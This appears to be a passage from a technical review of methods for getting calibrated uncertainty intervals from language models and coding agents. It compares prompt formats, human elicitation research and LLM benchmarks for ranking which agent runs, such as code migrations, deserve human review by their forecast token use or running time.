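Most of the cost comes from reading the task, because the answer is short. If the forecaster reads 50,000 tokens of code first, one call adds 1% to 2.5% to the cost of a migration that uses 2 to 5 million tokens. Nineteen calls add 19% to 48%, unless the provider charges less for repeated input.

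### Two bounds

The simplest prompt names a level and asks for a range:

> Give a lower and an upper bound, in minutes, so that the running time has a 90% chance of falling between them.

When people are asked for a range, they usually give one that is too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges for facts such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight, and some sets of intervals were only 40% as wide as they should have been. Asking for each bound separately helped. According to figures that the philosopher Mandelkern cites, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% when they answered a separate question for each bound.

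Wider intervals don't always contain the correct answer more often. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had 103 people forecast the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Asking for the two bounds separately gave wider 90% intervals than asking for both in a single question (33°F against 24°F on average), but both methods gave intervals that contained the actual temperature 74% of the time.

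Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for language models. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the first bound is already in its context when it writes the second. Asking for each bound independently therefore takes two calls, and these can return a lower bound above the upper one.

Changing the confidence level named in the prompt may change the interval less than one would expect. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) found that people gave ranges of about the same width whatever level the instructions named. When asked how sure they were of their 90% intervals, they often said only about 50%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' nominal 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time.

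One response is to let the forecaster choose the level:

> What is the shortest time this run could realistically take? What is the longest? What is your best guess? How confident are you, as a percentage, that the running time will fall between your two limits?

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) compared this four-step question with a three-point one that fixes the confidence level in advance. Across two studies, one with 24 health experts and one with 34 ecologists and biologists, the four-step version reduced overconfidence by an estimated 0.61 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. This comparison also appears to be untested on models.

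The four-step format makes it harder to sort runs by width, because each range comes with its own confidence level. Suppose the agent answers 50 to 120 minutes and says it is 70% confident. If running times are lognormal, the matching 90% interval is 39 to 155 minutes. The engineer would have to convert all twenty ranges to the same level before comparing them.

A forecaster can also rate a range that it did not produce:

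> A colleague expects this run to take between 40 and 150 minutes. How likely is the running time to fall in that range?

Haran and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people rated other people's 90% intervals as having less than a 90% chance of containing the true value. A follow-up method widens or narrows the range until the stated chance reaches the desired level, which takes several calls. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) offers a partial parallel in models to the finding about people. It measures a model's confidence in the same multiple-choice answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own or as the user's. As the title indicates, models are overconfident in answers presented as their own. Presenting an interval as a colleague's may therefore be an easy way to get a more cautious rating, although the experiment did not involve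 intervals.

### Medians and other quantiles

Adding a middle value takes only a few more words:

> Give three running times in minutes: one that the run has a 5% chance of finishing under, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance.

The median shows whether the agent has allowed for a long upper tail. For bounds of 40 and 150 minutes, a lognormal distribution has a median of 77. If the agent gives 95, the midpoint, it may have just added and subtracted 55 minutes to get the bounds.

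Symmetric ranges fail mostly on the high side. Suppose the true distribution of a run's duration is lognormal, with a median of 80 minutes and a correct 90% interval of 35 to 182. An agent that gets the median and lower bound right, and mirrors the lower bound around the median, will give 35 to 125. The run then has a 19% chance, rather than 5%, of exceeding the upper bound.

A longer version also asks for the 25% and 75% quantiles. Half the running times should fall between them, so the company gets a second check on calibration from the same answers. The quantiles can cross, for example if the agent gives a median of 80 and a 75% quantile of 70. Software can detect this and either sort the numbers or ask again.

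Round numbers are harder to fix. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) explains that people treat multiples of five as round and read them as approximations. A model trained on human writing is likely to pick up the habit. Rounding does little harm to coverage, but it creates ties. If the agent answers "30 to 90 minutes" for twelve of the twenty services, the engineer cannot rank those twelve by width. Asking for more digits would break the ties but might not add information.

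### A mean with a standard deviation

> Choose a normal or lognormal distribution for the running time, and give its mean and standard deviation in minutes.

If the model gives a mean and a standard deviation, the company can calculate any quantile or the chance of passing any limit, but the results depend heavily on the shape it assumes for the distribution. With a mean of 80 minutes and a standard deviation of 60, a normal distribution gives a 90% interval of −19 to 179 minutes, while a lognormal distribution gives 21 to 192.

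Lognormal parameters are also easy to confuse with ordinary minutes or dollars. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) warns models about this in one of its prompts. The first parameter of a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of the median, so a model that enters 30 for a median of $30 has given a median of about $10 trillion.

*OpenEstimate* is the most direct comparison of these formats on the same questions. It asks for 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in training data, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and blood mercury levels in a given range. The researchers calculated the true values from datasets on health, salaries and company finance. They tested three prompts on two models, o4-mini and GPT-4o. The prompts asked for a distribution's parameters directly, for five quantiles, or for a mean and standard deviation. The choice of prompt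 made no important difference to accuracy or calibration, and neither did the system prompt, the temperature (which controls the output's randomness) or the reasoning effort.

The subject of the question mattered much more. For the finance questions, even the best models needed about three standard deviations either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal forecast needs 1.28. The researchers also measured the rank correlation between each model's stated uncertainty and its error, because the case for using width depends first on that relationship. Uncertainty was a good guide to error for the health questions but not reliably for the salary or finance ones, and the correlations varied more between subjects than between models.

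The result comes from only two models, and newer ones might respond differently to the three prompts. Still, it suggests that a company should put its effort into measuring error ranking on its own migrations rather than perfecting the wording. It can then choose the format that suits its trigger. Two bounds are enough for ranking by width, but a 90-minute maintenance window needs a format that gives the chance of exceeding 90 minutes.

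### Probabilities over bins

Bins give that chance directly if one of the edges is at the limit:

> Give the probability that the running time falls in each of these ranges: under 30 minutes, 30 to 60, 60 to 90, 90 to 120, 120 to 180, over 180. The probabilities must add up to 100%.

If the agent answers 3%, 22%, 35%, 22%, 13% and 5%, the chance of passing 90 minutes is 40%. To get a 90% interval, the company can assume the probability is spread evenly within each bin. The 5% quantile is then 33 minutes and the 95% quantile is 180 minutes.

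Haran and colleagues developed this format for people because it forces them to consider extreme values. In the Pittsburgh experiment, 90% intervals calculated from bins had a hit rate of 88%, compared with 74% for the other two formats (d = 0.57 and 0.53). The effect was larger in a second experiment with 116 people, where the hit rate was 74% for bins and 29% for a single range (d = 0.99).

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, dispute the explanation. They suspected that people put some probability in every bin because they think they are expected to, which widens the calculated interval without changing what anyone believes. So in ten preregistered studies, they measured confidence the same way for people who had filled in bins and people who hadn't. Filling in bins usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect.

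Another of their findings raises more doubt about a trigger based on width. Among 583 American football fans, willingness to bet on a prediction had a correlation of 0.28 with a direct rating of confidence in it, but only −0.05 with the width of a 90% interval, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If models behave the same way, asking them directly how likely an estimate is to be badly wrong could work better than asking for a range.

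The closest experiment on models asked for probabilities over possible answers instead of ranges of numbers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared asking for a single confidence figure with asking for a probability for every answer, including "None of the above", where the probabilities had to add up to 1. On multiple-choice questions, asking for the full set raised the chance that GPT-4.1 gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one from 65% to 76%. This improvement in ranking matters most for triage. Calibration error also fell from 0.26 to 0.14, but only to 0.22 when the probabilities did not have to add up to 1.

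With numbers, someone also has to choose the bins. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes the *histogram method*, which first asks for a minimum and maximum and then divides that range into equal parts. This adapts the bins to each service, but a minimum and maximum that are too close together will exclude extreme values. Fixed bins avoid that problem, but a service that needs 5 to 20 minutes would fall entirely into the first one. In Haran and colleagues' second experiment, bin size affected interval width, so using different bins for different services could also distort the ranking. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) points out in a review of clinical trials that quantile questions depend less on such choices.

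### Adding up the stages

> List the stages of this migration. For each stage, give a 90% interval for its running time in minutes.

A breakdown can show where the uncertainty lies, which helps a reviewer decide what to look at. The mistake is to add up the bounds. Suppose the agent gives these intervals and each stage follows a normal distribution:

| Stage | 90% interval (minutes) | Midpoint | Margin |
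|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the old code | 10 to 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Rewriting it | 30 to 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Testing | 15 to 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Deploying | 10 to 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Sum | 65 to 175 | 120 | 55 |

The sum of the bounds is a 90% interval only if all the stages run long or short together. If they are independent, the chance that all four finish below their lower bounds is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. A long stage will usually coincide with shorter ones. The variances add instead, so the margin for the total is:

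√(5² + 20² + 20² + 10²) = √925 ≈ 30 minutes

The correct 90% interval is then 90 to 150 minutes. The range of 65 to 175 would contain 99.7% of the running times.

If every pair of stages has a correlation of ρ, the square of the total margin is the sum of the squared margins plus 2ρ times the sum of the products of each pair of margins. Here that is 925 + 2,100ρ:

| Correlation between stages | 90% interval for the total (minutes) |
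|---|---|
| 0 | 90 to 150 |
| 0.5 | 76 to 164 |
| 1 | 65 to 175 |

Assuming independence can also be a mistake, because coding stages often share a cause of delay, such as messy old code that takes longer to read, rewrite and test. If the true correlation is 0.5, the interval of 90 to 150 covers only 74% of outcomes.

Adding up bounds also distorts the ranking of runs. For the same total uncertainty, splitting a job into four equal and independent stages doubles the summed width, and splitting it into sixteen quadruples it. An engineer who sorts by summed width could therefore review the runs with the most stages.

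When stage durations are skewed, even their medians don't sum to the median of the total. Four independent lognormal stages, each with a mean of 80 minutes and a median of 64, have a total median of about 300 minutes, while their medians sum to only 256. Means always sum to the mean of the total, but an estimate built from stages will still be too low if the agent forgets one.

The company can estimate correlations from past runs or ask the agent a conditional question, such as how long deployment will take if testing takes 55 minutes instead of 35. If the estimate for deployment rises from 20 to 25 minutes, the implied correlation is 0.5, because a perfect correlation would have raised it by its full margin of 10 minutes. Ordinary software can then do the rest of the arithmetic. *LEAP* (2026) divides the work of forecasting in a similar way. The model estimates how each piece of evidence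 bears on the question, without seeing the other pieces, and a separate probabilistic model combines the results.

### Repeated point estimates

Another approach avoids asking about uncertainty at all:

> How many minutes will this run take? Answer with a single number.

The company sends this prompt many times in separate conversations and looks at the spread of the answers. Nineteen answers are convenient because, on average, the range from the lowest to the highest has a 90% chance of containing a twentieth answer.

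However, that is a 90% interval for the model's next answer, not for the running time. If all nineteen answers are based on the test server working, they might all fall between 70 and 85 minutes, and the interval will leave out the main risk, which is that the server fails. A temperature of zero could shrink the spread to almost nothing without making the running time any more predictable. The spread can still be useful for ranking tasks if the model's answers vary more on tasks it understands poorly, but that needs testing.

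Asking for several estimates in one call is cheaper:

> Give five possible running times, each with a weight for how likely it is. The weights must add up to 1.

The five answers are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested this format on questions about probabilities. Asking for weights as well as candidates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. For answers that already had weights, using a weighted average instead of a simple one changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Asking for weights therefore raised error by changing the candidates themselves. Wang and colleagues got better results with probabilities over answers, but on a different kind of question, so a format that helps on one task may not help on another.

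### Token probabilities and hidden states

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it chooses one. Some providers show these probabilities, so a company can pose a yes-or-no question and read the answer from a single token:

> Will this run take more than 90 minutes? Answer yes or no.

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.6, the implied chance of "yes" is 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. Ranges are harder to read this way because a number often spans several tokens. After the digits "1" and "5", the model might stop at 15 or add a zero to make 150. Epstein and colleagues nevertheless reduced overconfidence at high confidence levels by using token probabilities.

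The model's *hidden states*, the internal values it computes while reading its input, contain some of the same information before it writes any digits. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the hidden states in the model's last eight layers. The probe first estimates the order of magnitude and then the value within it, which keeps the largest numbers from dominating the training.

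On synthetic sequences, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. On real data, such as records of births and airline passengers, coverage was 88.5% when the training data included the same datasets. It fell to 82.1% on datasets that were new to the probe, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on synthetic sequences. A related probe that predicted a single value was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples, without the need to generate them.

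These coverage figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's answers, so a probe can score well even if the model is badly overconfident about the world. The method also requires a new probe for each model and access to the model's internal activations, which companies that use a closed model through its provider don't have. A company that runs an open model could instead train a probe on the actual running times of past migrations, so that the probe predicts how long the work takes rather than the answer the model would have given.

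## Tests on numerical questions with known answers

The quickest way to test a model's intervals is to ask it about quantities that someone has already measured or that the news will soon report. Most of these tests measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A few also check whether wider intervals go with larger errors, which matters more than coverage for choosing which tasks to review.

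### Order-of-magnitude questions

Epstein and colleagues built the FermiEval benchmark from Science Olympiad questions that ask for a power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They tested three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok. For each of 500 test questions, the models had to give an interval with whole powers of ten as its endpoints.

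The confidence level requested in the prompt made almost no difference to how often the intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%. Asking for a higher level therefore doesn't add a safety margin. If errors in the exponent follow a normal distribution, the 90% intervals would have to be 1.8 times as wide to contain the answer 90% of the time, and the 99% intervals 2.8 times as wide to contain it 99% of the time.

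Intervals built from token probabilities had better coverage. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for a single whole number and recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled these to add up to 1, then selected numbers, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the nominal level. The interval runs from the lowest selected number to the highest.

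| Nominal level | Coverage, stated bounds | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated bounds | Score, token probabilities | Score, corrected bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The scores are interval scores, so lower is better. At the 90% level, token probabilities raised coverage by 22 percentage points but worsened the score, apparently because the added penalty for width exceeded the reduction in penalties for misses. A single unlikely number far from the others can greatly widen an interval.

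The last column shows the stated bounds after conformal correction, which here widens every interval by the same amount, calculated from errors on 500 other questions. Averaged over the three models, the correction lowered the score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. The correction doesn't change how the intervals rank by width. Epstein and colleagues don't report whether wider intervals had larger errors, and there are few different widths to compare because the bounds are whole powers of ten.

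### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of what it has inferred. Suppose the model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer. Each time it responds, it works from a slice that holds a share β of the probability and starts at a random place, and it treats the slice as the whole. Its 90% interval then runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the slice. If the true answer behaves like a draw from the full distribution, this means that:

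coverage = β × (1 − α)

With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% at a nominal 90%, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The observed coverage was 63%, 59% and 64% respectively, which is fairly close given a sampling error of about two percentage points.

Under this hypothesis, asking the same question many times can recover the full distribution. Take β = 0.65 and a 90% interval. The slice can start anywhere in the first 35% of the probability, and the lower bound lies a further 0.05 × 65% = 3.25% along. Over many repeats, the lower bounds therefore fall evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of the full distribution. The 5% quantile of all these bounds lies 5% of the way along that stretch, at 3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5%, which is exactly where the lower bound should be. The general version is:

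αβ/2 + (α/2) × (1 − β) = α/2

The β terms cancel, so nobody needs to know the size of the slice. The same argument works for the upper bounds. If the hypothesis is right, a company could correct an agent's intervals without any record of past errors.

The paper proves this theorem but does not test it on a model. One test would be to ask a model for the same interval fifty times at an ordinary temperature. If β is 0.65 and the full distribution is normal, the lower bounds should range over about 1.5 standard deviations, nearly the width of a typical single interval. If the bounds barely varied, that would refute the hypothesis. A second test would check the coverage of the pooled bounds. If coverage stayed far below 90%, the main problem would be the full distribution, which the theorem can recover but not correct.

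### Forecasts of news events

A model may already have read the answers to public quiz questions. Qin and Andriushchenko avoided this by using 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question was about the size of the year's shortfall in the silver supply. In the main version of the test, models could search about 320,000 news articles from earlier in 2025 before giving a 90% interval. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model.

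When the prompt named no confidence level, the intervals of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 68% and 67% of the outcomes. Asking for 90% intervals raised coverage to 75% and 74% and improved the interval scores by about 35%. When asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, three models gave wider ranges at higher levels, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the level. The perception-tunnel formula predicts this growing shortfall, but so would many other explanations.

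More reasoning also helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 73%. GPT-5.1's coverage was best at medium effort, at 78%, and fell to 76% at high effort.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Across the models, extra reasoning widened the 95% intervals without significantly changing their coverage, which was between 9% and 44%. In a smaller experiment, access to web search more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error.

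The two studies may disagree because the models had different material to reason about. Qin and Andriushchenko supplied background text when they varied the reasoning effort, while Hobor and colleagues asked for figures that don't appear word for word in any published source. Longer reasoning can help a model get more out of a text, but it can't supply a missing fact. If this is why the results differ, extra reasoning would improve the agent's interval for the billing migration only after the agent had read the code.

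In the forecasting test, coverage was lower for large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10. When it was above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. This could matter more for estimates of token use, which runs into the millions, than for estimates of minutes. Asking for the answer in millions of tokens might help if models have trouble writing large numbers, but not if large quantities are harder to predict.

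### Intervals that agents calculate

Newer models still give intervals that are far too narrow, even when they can run statistical software. In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), an agent receives a table of data and a story about how its variables influence one another. It writes code to estimate the effect of one variable on another, with a 95% interval. The researchers simulated the data, so they know the true effects. Of 2,231 intervals from twelve models, 39% contained the true effect. For GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models tested, the figure was 46%.

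In 72% of the misses, the estimate was reasonably close to the true effect but the interval was too narrow. The typical interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect.

The agents' methods help to explain this. Nearly all the leading models' intervals came from a textbook formula or from *bootstrapping*, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. Both methods measure the uncertainty from limited data, but not the chance that the analysis is wrong. In one task, noisy measurements hid most of an effect of −0.121. All eight leading models gave intervals that missed the true value in all three attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1's interval was about −0.048 to 0.013. An agent that calculates its running time from the logs of earlier migrations could make a similar mistake, because its formula would leave out the chance that the new service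 is unlike the old ones.

Models that give narrow intervals are not always overconfident when they state probabilities. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answer questions about changes in land use from satellite images and report how confident they are. GPT-6 Astra was right in 98.9% of the runs in which it reported at least 90% confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all such runs, but they made up only 1.9% of its total. These tasks are too different from the interval tests for a fair comparison, but a team could easily ask its agent for both a range and the chance that a task will take more than 90 minutes, then check which is more reliable.

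### Does width rise with error?

The link that Qin and Andriushchenko found between width and error may partly come from dividing both by the true value, which can produce a trend even when the width carries no information. Suppose a forecaster answers "50 to 150" to every question, and the true values are 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150. The width divided by the true value falls from 2.0 to 0.67 as the true value rises, and the rank correlation between relative width and relative error is 0.46.

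Coverage also contributes to the trend. If an interval contains the true value, its midpoint can't be off by more than half the width, so narrow intervals that contain the true value always have small errors. Between 62% and 79% of each model's intervals contained it. A better test would be to compare how often narrow and wide intervals miss. Narrow intervals would miss far more often than wide ones if widths were random, and equally often if widths scaled with the errors. Another better test would be to correlate the logarithm of the upper bound divided by the lower with the logarithmic distance from the stated median to the true value, since neither measure divides by the true value.

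Another result from the same benchmark suggests that interval widths don't fully keep pace with the difficulty of the questions. Coverage fell from about 86% when a model searched the news once to 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think that models search more when a question is harder. If so, the models did not widen their intervals enough on the hard questions, and the number of searches would help predict error even when the width is known. But the figures combine all the models, so part of the drop could come from weaker models searching more.

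Leban and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made their data noisier. The agents' intervals widened as the problems got harder, but not enough. The median width of the intervals that missed the true answer doubled between the second-noisiest version of the data and the noisiest, yet coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the noisiest.

### Ranking errors on molecules

The most direct evidence on error ranking comes from chemistry. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that were current in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each prompt, they listed between 30 and about 1,000 molecules with a measured property, then asked the model to predict that property for a new molecule and give a standard deviation. They averaged three replies for each of 150 test molecules per dataset.

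Three of the four datasets were clean, meaning the test molecules did not appear in any of seven open collections of training text and the models could not reproduce the published values. One covers lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The other two each cover how strongly molecules block a particular enzyme, one linked to Alzheimer's disease and the other needed by the Covid-19 virus.

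On the clean datasets, the rank correlation between the stated standard deviation and the size of the error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and at most 0.46. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. As calculated earlier, a correlation of 0.3 makes the engineer's choice of checks only modestly better than random.

Even a perfect forecaster can't get a correlation close to 1 here, because an unpredictable quantity sometimes lands near the middle of its range by luck. Suppose errors are normal and about two-thirds of the true standard deviations lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. A forecaster who states every standard deviation exactly would then have a rank correlation of only about 0.45. The models may be closer to the limit than their low correlations suggest, and a better prompt may not help much. The limit would be higher for tasks that differ more in predictability.

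More examples in the prompt cut the prediction error by 8% to 37% but did not noticeably improve the ranking. A company that gives its agent records of past migrations might likewise get better estimates of running time without learning more about which estimates to distrust.

Classical statistical methods, trained on the same molecules, ranked their own errors about as well as language models did. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a rank correlation 0.26 higher than TabPFN, a model designed for small tables of data, on lipophilicity, but 0.12 lower on the Covid-19 dataset. A company with good logs might therefore get equally useful interval widths, at very little cost, by fitting an ordinary statistical model to them. It may not need many logs to match a language model that hasn't seen them. On population and salary questions, Renda and colleagues found that a model's estimate was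 about as informative as five samples from the real data.

### The most certain half

Busch and colleagues also measured how much the error falls when only the half of the predictions with the smallest stated standard deviations are kept. This resembles skipping review of the agent's runs that look safest. They used the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. On the Covid-19 dataset, the error typically fell by 16% to 32% for the language models. For TabPFN, it fell by 33% to 51% once the model had at least 60 examples. On lipophilicity, the language models' error fell by at least as much as that of the classical methods when there were few examples.

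These results can vary considerably depending on which examples happen to be chosen. With 30 examples, the reduction for a single model differed by up to 22 percentage points between random sets. A team that tests its trigger on one batch of migrations can expect similar variation from batch to batch.

The models also gave few distinct standard deviations, between 7 and 37 in the 450 replies for each combination of model, dataset and number of examples. Averaging three replies separated some of the ties, but in 286 of 336 cases tied molecules still fell on both sides of the boundary between the certain and uncertain halves. This usually had little effect on the error. For the engineer, though, six migrations could tie for the last two places on the review list, and asking for each interval three times would be an easy way to separate some of them.

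### Familiar molecules and repeated answers

The models' stated uncertainty seems to depend heavily on how familiar a molecule looks. With 30 examples, they gave smaller standard deviations for molecules that resembled an example, with a typical rank correlation of −0.56 between standard deviation and similarity to the closest example. The errors were much less closely related to similarity, with a typical correlation of −0.21. If agents do the same with code, they might give wide ranges for services with unusual names or layouts and narrow ranges for ordinary-looking services with hidden problems.

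The three replies for each molecule also allow a small test of whether repeated point estimates can measure uncertainty. The spread of the three predictions ranked errors better than the stated standard deviation did in only 8 of 126 comparisons on clean data, and combining the two measures made no difference on average. Three replies are very few, so nineteen might do better. But up to a third of the molecules in a comparison received three identical predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the perception tunnel unless rounding hid the differences.

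Training can make the spread more informative. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewards a model for the quality of a whole set of sampled predictions instead of scoring each one separately. After this training, the spread of the samples matched the actual errors more closely than after ordinary fine-tuning or training that rewarded low squared error.

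### When the model remembers the answer

The fourth dataset in the molecular study records how well molecules dissolve in water, and six of the seven models had memorised part of it. On this dataset, the rank correlations rose to between 0.4 and 0.6. Busch and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' partial ability to tell which values they had memorised. That can't be the whole explanation, because TabPFN reached similar correlations without having seen any published values.

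Memory affected the stated uncertainty, but not enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5's typical error was 0.42 times its stated standard deviation on molecules whose value at least one model had reproduced, and 1.27 times on the rest. Its ranges were too wide for the remembered molecules and too narrow for the others. The spread of repeated answers worked much better here than the stated standard deviation, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.40 respectively for this model, because a model that remembers a value tends to repeat it.

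So a test on public data can make a model's uncertainty look more useful than it would be on new work. FermiEval's questions are public too, so the models tested on it may have seen some of the answers. The agent can't recall the running time of the billing migration, because nobody has published it.

### Facts about the world and forecasts of a run

In all these tests, the answer is the same whichever model makes the forecast, as with a molecule's lipophilicity. The length of a migration, however, depends on the agent that carries it out, the route it takes and the mistakes it makes. A good range therefore requires information about the agent's own behaviour. Text written before a model existed can't contain records of its runs, although later training on its own attempts might supply some.

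Error ranking could be better or worse for an agent's own work than for molecules. An agent can read the code and try a few tests before it gives a range, which might help it tell easy jobs from hard ones. But chance strongly affects how long a run takes, and no range can show in advance which runs will be unlucky.

The same correlation is also less useful to an engineer than to a chemist. A chemist can measure the molecules with the largest stated uncertainty and replace each prediction with the right answer, but an engineer who reviews a migration with a wide interval isn't guaranteed to find the right answer.

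## Agents' forecasts of their own token use and running time

Researchers who study how well agents forecast their own work usually ask for a single number, such as total tokens or minutes, before the run begins. Lin and colleagues are an exception, since they ask for a new interval at every step. Studies that collect only single numbers can't show whether wider intervals go with larger errors, but they do show how large the errors are, and therefore how wide a well-calibrated interval would have to be.

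### How much identical runs differ

Two runs of the same task rarely use the same number of tokens, even at a temperature of zero. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains that the output of hosted models still varies slightly, and that one different tool call can change the rest of the run.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured how much the cost of running the Kimi K3 model varied. The model worked on five GitHub issues, each described in 12 ways, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination was run 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs. The typical *geometric standard deviation* of the cost was 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs cost between the usual amount divided by 1.34 and the usual amount times 1.34. If costs are lognormal, a 90% interval runs from the usual amount divided by 1.62 (1.34^1.645) to the usual amount times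 1.62, so its upper bound is 2.6 times its lower bound.

The upper end of the interval for the billing migration, 5 million tokens, is 2.5 times the lower end, 2 million. The interval is therefore wide enough to cover ordinary variation between runs, but it leaves no room for the agent being wrong about how many tokens the migration usually uses.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real GitHub issues with tests. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but token use differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same issue. That maximum is the best-known figure on this subject, and a spread of 1.34 looks small beside it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) provides another check, with ten runs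 per task. The last column of the table below shows what a lognormal spread of 1.34 would produce.

| Measure | Observed | Expected from a spread of 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Dearest ÷ cheapest of 4 runs, average | about 2 | 1.9 |
| Dearest ÷ cheapest of 10 runs, typical | about 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Largest gap in about 4,000 groups of 4 runs | 30 | 5 to 6 |

The typical figures agree well, although some are in dollars and others in tokens. The 30-fold gap doesn't fit them, so a few runs must go wrong in a way that ordinary variation can't explain. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in the more expensive runs of an issue, which suggests that they were repeating work without making progress. Smékal would have seen less of this, because each run had to stop at 120 turns or $4, and the model solved four of the five issues at least 98% of the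 time. An interval based on typical runs will miss the rare, very expensive ones.

The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, which is a good reason to compare widths on a logarithmic scale.

In Smékal's experiment, cutting a full specification down to a short description of the problem raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 13% to 115% on individual issues, but no version changed the spread between runs much. Smékal removed detail without changing which fix was correct, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of ambiguity in the earlier example, where an unanswered question about the administration pages made the correct interval much wider. It does suggest that a short description should raise an agent's estimate more than it widens the range.

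### Token forecasts before the run

To test forecasts, Bai and colleagues gave the agent its usual tools and told it to estimate how many tokens it would need to fix an issue, but not to fix it. The agent could read the code and run existing tests. It then had to list the stages of the job and estimate the input tokens (those the model reads) and output tokens (those it writes) for each stage. Every model made three forecasts per issue.

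The correlations between forecast and actual token use ranged from 0.04 to 0.39. Random variation between runs can't explain such low correlations, because actual use was averaged over four runs. All eight models underestimated both input and output tokens. The input forecasts were worse, staying within a narrow range even when actual use reached the millions.

Under the bivariate normal model used earlier, with a correlation of 0.39, a run in the top fifth by forecast has a 38% chance of being in the top fifth by actual use. An engineer who picked the four migrations with the highest forecasts would find, on average, about 1.5 of the four with the highest actual use, compared with 0.8 by picking four at random.

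The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of 1.27 million tokens, which might have lowered the models' forecasts, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without it. They used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 because most of the other models failed to follow the instructions without the example. The underestimates got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, which shows that the example had improved the forecasts.

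These forecasts can be expensive relative to the task. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% of what the task cost and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%, while the forecasts of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task. For twenty migrations of equal size, forecasts at 32% would together cost as much as 6.4 migrations. More expensive forecasts weren't reliably more accurate, since the two models with the most expensive forecasts did not have the highest correlations.

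The agents also had to state their confidence in each forecast as a number from 0 to 1. Comparing confidence with error would directly test whether the agents' less confident forecasts were less accurate, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

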